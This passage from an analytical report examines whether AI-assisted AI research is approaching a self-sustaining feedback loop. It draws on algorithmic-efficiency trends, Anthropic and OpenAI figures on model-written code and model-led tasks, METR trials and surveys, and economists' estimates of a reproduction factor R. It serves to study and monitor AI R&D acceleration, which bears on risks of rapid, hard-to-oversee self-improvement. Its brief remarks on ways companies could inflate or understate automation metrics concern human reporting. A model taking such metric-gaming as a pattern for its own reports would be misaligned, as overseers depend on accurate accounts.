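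Drops in training cost also need to be separated into their causes. Gundlach estimates that training the largest GPT-2 model cost up to $50,000 in 2019, and a 2024 replication cost $672, about 74 times less. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of 10 or 11. The replication also needed about a third as many calculations, mainly because it used better data and repeated it fewer times. The remaining factor of a little over two would come from running the hardware more efficiently, but the 2019 figures are so uncertain that this gain may not be real.

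Falling prices can still be evidence that AI is helping to improve AI. The newsletter Latent Space reported in *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* that OpenAI's model had optimised the software that serves it to users. An improvement like this lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, even if the next model costs as much to train. It helps less if research requires the newest models, because the cost of running those has been rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*.

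### Other reasons for a shorter doubling time

Suppose a laboratory's doubling time fell from 7.6 months to 5. The simplest explanation would be more research effort. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, as earlier, doubling both staff and experiment compute would produce the whole change. Chips the laboratory bought to run its AI researchers would also count as an added input, even though the researchers are part of the loop.

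The laboratory might also have bought better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that cleaner and more carefully chosen training data explain most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenues of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he can tell. The same gain in efficiency could come from data that the laboratory's own models produced on existing chips, which would be part of the loop, or from data produced by thousands of newly hired experts, which would be an outside input.

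Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make efficiency appear to jump. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, BERT, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. That makes it look 33 times as efficient, but training both models took 3 per cent more compute than training BERT alone. Ho adds that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't by itself let a laboratory reach new ones with the same compute. Efficiency estimates should therefore include the compute for any larger "teacher" model.

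A single discovery can also shorten the doubling time temporarily. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models were worth about ten times as much training compute on some benchmarks. If a laboratory normally gains threefold a year, one such discovery would raise that year's gain to thirtyfold, and the doubling time would drop to 2.4 months before returning to 7.6. Epoch AI attributes a recent acceleration in several capability measures to reasoning models.

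An unchanged doubling time does not rule out a stronger feedback loop either. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, when growth in experiment compute slows, algorithmic progress eventually slows in proportion. If that happened just as AI systems became more useful as researchers, the two effects could cancel out.

### How many months of data?

The table shows roughly how long a change in the doubling time would have to last before observers had enough data to detect it. A change counts as detected when the new trend differs from the old one by two standard errors, a common threshold. The calculation assumes that observers get one estimate of frontier efficiency every three months, that the errors are independent, and that the old doubling time was exactly 7.6 months.

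| New doubling time | Months needed if estimates are typically off by a factor of 2 | Months needed if they are typically off by a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 30 | 15 |
| 3.8 months | 18 | 9 |

These are minimum times, because nobody knows the old trend exactly. A discovery such as reasoning models could also pass this test, so the series would have to continue well beyond it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows as much as it did between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute includes purchased chips, so even that growth would not isolate the contribution of AI-driven research.

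Public estimates are unlikely to achieve the smaller error, because leading companies have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024. In the time-horizon example, effective compute had to grow about 14-fold a year. Efficiency would be doubling every 8.3 months if training compute grew fivefold instead of fourfold, and every 5.5 months if it grew threefold. A wrong estimate of compute growth could therefore create or hide the whole change observers were looking for.

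Post-training makes efficiency gains harder to measure. According to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Anyone who assumed that each new flagship takes more compute than the last would have underestimated the efficiency gain. Counting only pretraining compute would lead to an overestimate, because improvements from the extra post-training would be credited to better methods.

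A laboratory knows its own compute and could detect a change much sooner. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown proposed that developers routinely report how much compute they need to reach fixed targets, which they can read from the learning curves of ordinary experiments. They also suggested treating a doubling time of five years as a sign that progress had slowed.

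## What does the share of code and experiments done by models show?

In 2026, several leading AI companies began publishing the share of their work done by AI. The shares are large and have grown quickly, but they are hard to compare because each company counts something different. A company can also automate most of its work without making its research much faster.

### What "written by" and "led by" mean

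Favaro and Clark report in an article for Anthropic that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code merged into the company's production codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. A line counts as Claude's if the company's records attribute it to Claude, even though engineers direct and review the work. The 80 per cent figure probably understates Claude's share of merged code, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include some that ordinary software generated. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

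*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an earnings call by Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the figure that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google. Much of that code presumably has nothing to do with developing AI models, so this share is even further removed from AI research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a measure that counts tasks instead of lines of code. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that to lead a task, Claude must complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision.

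IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work but fully autonomous in none of it. Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from below 1 per cent in February.

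Such a figure depends on how the company weights its tasks. If Claude leads 260 tasks out of 1,000, and these take a person two hours each while the others take ten, then it leads 26 per cent of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 7 per cent of the hours. The figure also depends on the rater, since a newer model might judge the same work differently. To compare two dates fairly, a company would have to apply the same rater to the records from both.

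The gap between how much code models write and how much work they lead is consistent with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. This gives the growth in the share but not its level. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent, but a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would mean something very different from a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay,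 grew at a similar pace, about 64-fold over six months if it doubles monthly.

### Eight times as many lines

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company believes this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 640, or 80 per cent. Even if Claude had taken over all of the original 100 lines, 540 of its lines would be additional. Most of Claude's share is therefore code that nobody would have written before, and its value could be anywhere from very high to almost nothing.

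Some of the work done by models is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But the company had never thought the job was worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting it as four years of extra output would exaggerate its value.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A commenter on its blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, since having AI changes what work a company does.

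### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Even when AI takes over work that people really used to do, the remaining work limits the gain. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share $p$ of the original working time and does it $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly, the other 20 per cent still takes a fifth of the original time, so output can rise at most fivefold. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, the limit is 3.6 times the original output. The figures in the table are for AI that needs no time.

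| Share of original working time that AI takes over | Highest possible output | Gain from automating one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2% |
| 80% | 5 times | 5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 11% |
| 98% | 50 times | 100% |

Anthropic has already run into such a limit. As its staff merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

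The gain is smaller if AI takes over the quicker tasks. Suppose programming takes up 40 per cent of a laboratory's staff time, and AI writes 80 per cent of the lines, but these are the easy ones that used to take half of the programming time. AI then saves 20 per cent of all working time, and output rises by at most a quarter. If checking AI's code takes up another 5 per cent of the original time, the gain falls to 18 per cent. An 80 per cent share of code is therefore compatible with both an 18 per cent gain and a fivefold one.

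These limits assume fixed proportions, as in Tadepalli's extreme case. A laboratory could exceed them if it can test many ideas instead of thinking hard about a few.

### Why a share is not a reproduction factor

The share of work done by models describes a laboratory at one moment, but R depends on what changes when the models improve. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work in two laboratories, and both receive a model that is 10 per cent more capable. Research effort rises by 8 per cent in the first, which has spare reviewers, and by 1 per cent in the second, where reviewers already have more code than they can read. The response of research effort to capability, $\varepsilon_{E,C}$, is therefore about 0.8 in the first laboratory and 0.1 in the second. If the laboratories are otherwise the same, R is eight times as high in the first.

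The share also does not show how fast research is getting harder. In Forethought's example of a fully automated laboratory with an r of 0.7, AI's share is 100 per cent, but progress still slows.

Growth in a share is somewhat more informative than the share itself. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent within about six months, which is hard to explain without better models. But staff were also learning to use agents and the company was buying chips, neither of which comes from the loop. To estimate $\varepsilon_{E,C}$, the company would have to record how much more research the same staff did with the same compute after each new model arrived.

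The table above also shows why a share that has nearly stopped rising is not reassuring. One more percentage point adds 1.4 per cent to output when AI does a quarter of the work, but doubles output when AI does 98 per cent. Chan and colleagues warn that one task that still needs people, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back a laboratory that has automated almost everything else. Automating that task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured share.

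### Small shares of decisive work

Counting lines can also make AI's role look too small. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted text from the company's coding agents by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. This fits the company's statement that people still set its priorities. However, a decision to switch training methods may take a paragraph, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Planning's share of the text would therefore hardly change even if agents took over all such decisions.

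The history of algorithms suggests that a few decisions can matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains in pretraining efficiency from 2012 to 2023 to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. An AI that proposed those two changes without writing any code would have contributed more to those gains than one that wrote all the other code.

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well. The two positions partly address different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured only efficiency, but a laboratory also has to do a lot of routine engineering before it can train a larger model. With a fixed number of chips, however, research can sustain itself only through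 better methods. If most of those come from rare ideas, the share of routine work done by AI is a poor guide to R.

### Spending on AI and on people

Worthless code inflates a measure of spending less easily than a count of code, because someone has to pay for it. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share, the percentage of all AI research and development spending that goes to compute. This share should rise as AI replaces staff, but it also rises when a company trains a larger model, wastes compute or pays more for chips.

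A better ratio would compare the cost of research inference compute with the pay of research staff. A cost-minimising laboratory's spending shares equal its elasticities, so this ratio would help estimate one of the terms in R. OpenAI has published part of the data. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, so the average must be at least $940. If a researcher cost the company an assumed $2,800 a day, AI would account for at least a quarter of its spending on research labour. At half the customer price, which may be closer to what running the models costs OpenAI, the minimum would be 14 per cent. A company could therefore almost double or halve the indicator by choosing a different price. The ratio can also fall when AI does more work, if the unit cost of running models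 drops faster than their use grows.

OpenAI also compares the working time of agents and people. In August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent that runs around the clock completes three eight-hour workdays a day, so this is roughly one agent running continuously for each person at work. The total includes all the time agents spend running, whether or not they solve the problem they are working on, so the company could raise the figure just by leaving more agents running.

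Shares of compute can shift for reasons unrelated to automation. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research computers in August, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, and most of the freed compute went to other models. According to IT之家, Anthropic's first published breakdown of its compute covers one week in July. A single week could easily be unrepresentative, and a company could choose a week that makes it look good.

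### Where researchers' time goes

Calculating the effect of bottlenecks requires knowing the share of working time that AI takes over, which counts of lines or tokens don't measure. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify the activity on researchers' screens as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI or reviewing its output. A large shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

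A record of how researchers spend their time has to begin before AI changes the work. Once AI has taken over a task, people spend their time on whatever is left, so a later survey would show them almost fully occupied with work AI cannot do. A laboratory with records from both periods could see which tasks now took less time and which had become bottlenecks. If reviewing grew from 10 to 40 per cent of researchers' time, for example, a better coding model would probably do little to speed up research.

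OpenAI has indirect evidence of one such change. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance fell. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) adds measures of how researchers spend their time and of agent use relative to the cost of human labour.

Screen records miss the thinking people do away from their desks, and they can shift when a company's priorities change, even if nothing has been automated. A company could also easily make itself look more automated through its choice of categories, for example by counting an hour spent rewriting an agent's faulty code as "directing AI".

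### Experiments without a person

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company notes that its compute had also grown, and the count does not distinguish experiments that agents designed from those they only launched. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed at least one human intervention.

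A more useful indicator would be the share of experiments in which AI chose the question, designed the test, ran it and interpreted the result without human correction. A laboratory should weight each experiment by the compute it used, since an agent can split one experiment into a hundred trivial variations. It would also have to record rejected proposals, because a company could call an experiment autonomous after a person had rejected ten earlier proposals.

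Autonomy also doesn't guarantee useful results. In an Anthropic project on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, Claude agents designed every experiment, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

### Improvements that reach the next model

Burtsev's operational closure measures whether AI's results reach the next model. The shares a laboratory could collect that come closest to this measure are those that track improvements through to adoption.

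Suppose AI-made changes yield efficiency gains of 20 points in small tests. Reviewers reject changes worth 4 points, another 8 points disappear in larger training runs, and changes worth 2 points arrive too late for the next model. The remaining 6 points give a closure of 0.3. The losses at each stage also show what to fix. The largest loss here occurs in larger training runs, so tests that better predict what works at scale would help this laboratory more than faster review.

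AI's share of adopted improvements is easier to collect, but it is a different quantity from closure. If AI contributes 6 points and people contribute another 6, AI's share is 50 per cent. If people contribute only 2, AI's share rises to 75 per cent, although AI has contributed no more and closure is still 0.3. A laboratory therefore also needs a record of the AI-made changes it did not adopt. Closure in Burtsev's model also refers to gains in research productivity, so efficiency gains only approximate it.

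The laboratory should add up the sizes of the improvements, because a count would give a minor speed-up the same weight as the transformer. It could measure size by retraining a model without each change, as Gundlach and colleagues did, although this becomes expensive for large models. Assigning credit is harder. If a researcher has an idea and an agent implements it, corrects it and gets it working, the laboratory could reasonably attribute the result to either. Recording separately who proposed, built and approved each change would at least make that choice visible.

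A company could raise its measured closure without improving its research by logging only the AI-made changes that were almost certain to pass. It could also approve changes with less scrutiny, which would raise closure until the defects appeared. Chan and colleagues propose recording defects in AI-made work and when people discover them, which would help expose this. They also warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

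Outside auditors could check the records but might not be able to publish what they found. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see all of it.

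## How much more research gets done because of AI, and is it enough?

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time. Estimates for 2026 mostly lie between about 1.4 and 4. These estimates are the best public evidence on $\varepsilon_{E,C}$, the response of research effort to AI capability, which is the least known term in R. Under economists' central assumptions, even a fourfold uplift gives an R below one, but a different estimate of algorithmic progress would put R above one.

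### Developers who were slower and felt faster

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one at METR with 16 programmers. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from a large open-source project they knew well. There were 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI, which usually meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look useful by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

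The programmers' tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The tools are several generations old, and fewer than half of the programmers had used that code editor before. They were also working on mature projects with strict standards, where their own knowledge was hard to improve on. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured will matter for longer, because most of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

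### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, making them 1.22 times as fast, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. But both confidence intervals include a slowdown, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning programmers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

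METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers withhold tasks where it helps. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for 30 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15 per cent of the total time. If the programmer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only about 6 per cent.

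The actual saving across both groups was also about 6 per cent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data and raises the speedup to about 20 per cent, using assumptions about the missing tasks and people deliberately chosen to give a high estimate. This is still far below the speedups that people in AI companies report, although the trial tested tools from 2025 on open-source projects.

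The trial also had a timing problem that better recruitment would not solve. Programmers who run several agents at once often work on something else while they wait, so they cannot say how long any one task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models do speed up experienced programmers, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover whole jobs, but the answers depend on whether respondents are estimating the time saved or the value of the extra output. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on four analyses of ten hours each. With AI, an analysis takes eight hours, and an interactive chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand, too long to be worth making, takes one. The researcher now completes four analyses and eight charts a week. Doing all of that without AI would have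 taken 200 hours, so the work goes five times as fast. But if each chart is worth only 15 per cent of an analysis, the week's output has risen from 4 analyses to the equivalent of 5.2, or 1.3 times as much.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For value, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. One version asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would have to hire as a replacement. Only the gain in value is relevant to R, because extra work that a laboratory barely needs does not improve its algorithms.

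Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and people who like AI may have been more willing to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave a figure of at least ten on two or more value questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

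Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The programmers in the first trial, who used AI from about that time, believed they were 1.25 times as fast but were actually slower. If respondents still overestimated by the same factor, a reported uplift of 2 would mean a true uplift of about 1.3, and a reported 4 would mean about 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, since people now have much more experience with AI but also use it for a wider range of work.

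Records of AI use avoid some of these errors of memory. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. But the analysis covers only tasks that people chose to give to an AI, which are the ones where AI helps most. The researcher behind it treats the results as a soft upper bound and believes the true uplift is substantially lower.

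### Anthropic's fourfold figure

The highest widely cited estimate comes from Anthropic, a frontier AI company, whose technical staff estimated in a survey that they were about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic published the result in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies a new model). According to The Decoder, 130 employees answered the survey, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

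METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. The later survey was larger, but the system card did not give the wording of the survey question.

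The wording matters because "four times as productive" has several meanings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes three of them:

- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees of the same quality.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

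Extra employees are worth much less than faster ones because adding people requires more coordination. The third meaning has the same problem as the charts in the example above. For the first meaning, Redwood guesses about 1.55, with low confidence.

Anthropic also has evidence that first impressions of AI's contribution are too favourable. In the weeks after Mythos Preview became available inside the company, employees credited it with several major independent research contributions. When the company followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases of apparent discovery, the model had competently carried out a person's idea.

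### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift from the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic, rather than from people's opinions (Kwa, 2026). If researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and AI helps only with coding, the uplift can be calculated using the standard model in which code and other work can partly replace each other ($\sigma$ equal to one). In that model, research output rises by a factor equal to the square root of the increase in code, so the uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

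The estimated uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, which $\sigma$ measures. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, code replaces other work poorly, so researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. They must then code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, but they have many more hours for everything else, and the uplift is 2.75. If $\sigma$ is 2, researchers shift towards coding and spend 83 per cent of their time on it. They then need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code, and the uplift is 2.9. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

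The calculation also tests the assumption that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If that were true and coding took half of researchers' time, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that researchers can make good use of extra code or that much of the new code has little value.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.8 lowers the uplift to about 2. People may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools they could do without. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is still about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would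 give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

His colleague Nate Rush disagrees about how much to rely on one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The square-root rule would then give an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood's guess. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by having reviewers compare random samples of old and new code for length and usefulness.

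### From uplift to a reproduction factor

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to check whether AI research has reached the threshold, where the product $r\times\varepsilon_{E,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}$ equals one. They keep their estimate of 1 for r, the return to research effort, and use 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, the response of capability to efficiency. The 6.5 depends on their capability scale, on which one ECI point raises the natural logarithm of capability by one. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, and a doubling adds about 4.5. The 6.5 is the slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute, so using it here assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

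With those two values, the condition becomes

$$\varepsilon_{E,C}>\frac{1}{6.5}\approx0.15$$

With an r of 1, a laboratory keeps up its pace only if each additional ECI point adds about 15 per cent to its research effort. Effort has to double every time efficiency does, and a doubling of efficiency makes the laboratory's models 4.5 points better, so those 4.5 points must supply the whole doubling of effort. For example, Anthropic would be at the threshold if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

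To estimate the actual gain, the economists looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI provided no uplift when 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, since studies from that time do not clearly show any, and that it now provides the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey. The average gain per point is then

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx0.087$$

or about 9 per cent, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold.

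Their comparison of 9 with 15 per cent translates directly into a reproduction factor. This step and the rest of the arithmetic on R in this section are the reference's own:

$$R=1\times0.087\times6.5\approx0.56$$

At that value, feedback from AI would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast as without it. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold for R to average one over the 16 points.

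### How fragile is 0.56?

The table gives R for each uplift estimate. The third column uses the economists' assumption that efficiency triples every year. The fourth uses tenfold yearly growth, Ho's best guess for all of training. It leaves the growth of research effort unchanged, so r rises from 1 to 2.1.

| Uplift over the 16 points | Basis | R if efficiency grows threefold a year | R if it grows tenfold a year |
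|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Low end of METR's survey | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1.55 | Redwood's guess | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 2 | High end of METR's survey | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 0.56 | 1.2 |

Halving the uplift from 4 to 2 halves R, and changing the efficiency estimate can more than double it. With a fourfold uplift, R is 0.36 at the low end of Ho's interval for efficiency growth (twofold a year) and 2.0 at the high end (fiftyfold a year). Uncertainty about how fast algorithms have been improving is therefore enough by itself to put R above or below the threshold.

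A higher estimate of efficiency growth does not necessarily mean a higher r, though, because research effort may also have grown faster than the economists assumed, especially since laboratories began spending heavily on inference compute for research. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency grew tenfold, r would be 1.4, and a fourfold uplift would give an R of 0.80. Any update to the growth of efficiency therefore needs a matching update to the growth of effort over the same years.

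The uplift and the capability gain also come from different models. Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gain from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above 3.7 Sonnet, R would be 0.45. R would also change if AI was already making researchers 1.3 times as productive in early 2025, as METR's respondents recalled. The rise since then would be only threefold, and R would be 0.46.

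Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate $\varepsilon_{E,C}$ that doesn't use uplift. Having a better model is roughly like having more copies of the old one. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one ECI point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on what share of its research budget a laboratory spends on running AI researchers. If that share were 20 per cent, each point would add 3 to 6 per cent to research effort, and R would be between 0.20 and 0.39.

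By this method, if r is 1, a laboratory could not reach the threshold until it spent at least half of its research budget on inference compute for research. The trade-off figures are weak because they date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks and models. The spending share is missing, but laboratories already know theirs and could publish it without running any experiment.

### More productive researchers with the same chips

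If AI makes researchers four times as productive but they have no more compute for experiments, total research effort rises less than fourfold. Redwood estimates that research effort grows with labour to the power of 0.55 and with compute to the power of 0.45. On that estimate, research effort would rise by a factor of about 2.1, and R would fall from 0.56 to 0.31. If the exponent on labour were only a third, in line with the budget shares discussed earlier, R would be 0.19. Even with tenfold efficiency growth, an exponent of 0.55 gives an R of 0.65. The case with an R of 1.2 therefore requires both fast algorithmic progress and a full fourfold rise in total research effort.

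Anthropic makes the same distinction but thinks the loss is much larger. In the system card, it estimated that Mythos Preview had sped up its overall progress less than twofold, and that doubling it this way would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one its staff reported. Redwood is very sceptical of this. Counting progress from larger training runs as well as from better algorithms, it estimates that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast and that an uplift of about 5.3 times would double it.

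The two positions imply very different gains from better AI. If a fortyfold uplift doubles overall progress and the relationship follows a simple power law, a fourfold uplift makes progress just 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic did not publish the model behind its estimate. It may also have been discounting its own survey. If so, its disagreement with Redwood is less about research than about how to interpret the staff's answers.

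Progress could be fast even if R is low. Using Redwood's weights, Kwa calculates that research would go about five times as fast if compute grew eightfold over two years and uplift reached 3.5. AI's help with labour would account for a factor of 2 and the extra compute for a factor of 2.5.

### Is the average out of date?

The 9 per cent gain is an average over all 16 ECI points, so recent gains could be larger. For example, uplift could have risen from 1 to 1.6 over the first 12 points and from 1.6 to 4 over the last four. If r were 1 and the uplift counted in full, R would then have been 0.25 over the first 12 points and 1.5 over the last four, with an average of 0.56. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold well before the long-run average showed it.

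Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise with capability. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, both of which were almost useless for research. Anthropic's record of merged code fits this pattern. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

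By the square-root rule, uplift would have risen from 1.6 to 2.8 in those two quarters. With an r of 1 and the full uplift counted, R would have exceeded one only if the models gained less than about 3.8 ECI points over the same period. With Redwood's weight for labour, the limit would be 2.1 points. Mythos Preview, a large step up, arrived during this time, so a gain that small seems unlikely. Staff may also have been learning to get more out of existing models, which raises uplift without any change in capability.

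METR's survey offers less support for a steep rise. Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, an increase of about 54 per cent, but expected it to reach only 2.5 by March 2027, a further 25 per cent. Such forecasts may be too cautious. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's later estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

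### An experiment to measure the missing term

Most uplift studies compare AI with no AI, but the useful comparison for R is between a better model and a slightly worse one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could run one by randomly assigning research teams to the current model or an older one. The teams would have the same staffing and experiment compute, and would all work on the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a small model to a set standard.

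To express the results as research effort, the company would also give some teams the older model but more people and more compute. Suppose the current model is four ECI points better, and teams with the older one need 40 per cent more of both inputs to make equal progress. The response of research effort is then $\ln(1.4)/4$, or about 0.084 per point. With the economists' other values, R would be 0.55. This design avoids having to convert labour uplift into research effort, because any shortage of compute would already have limited the progress of the teams with the better model.

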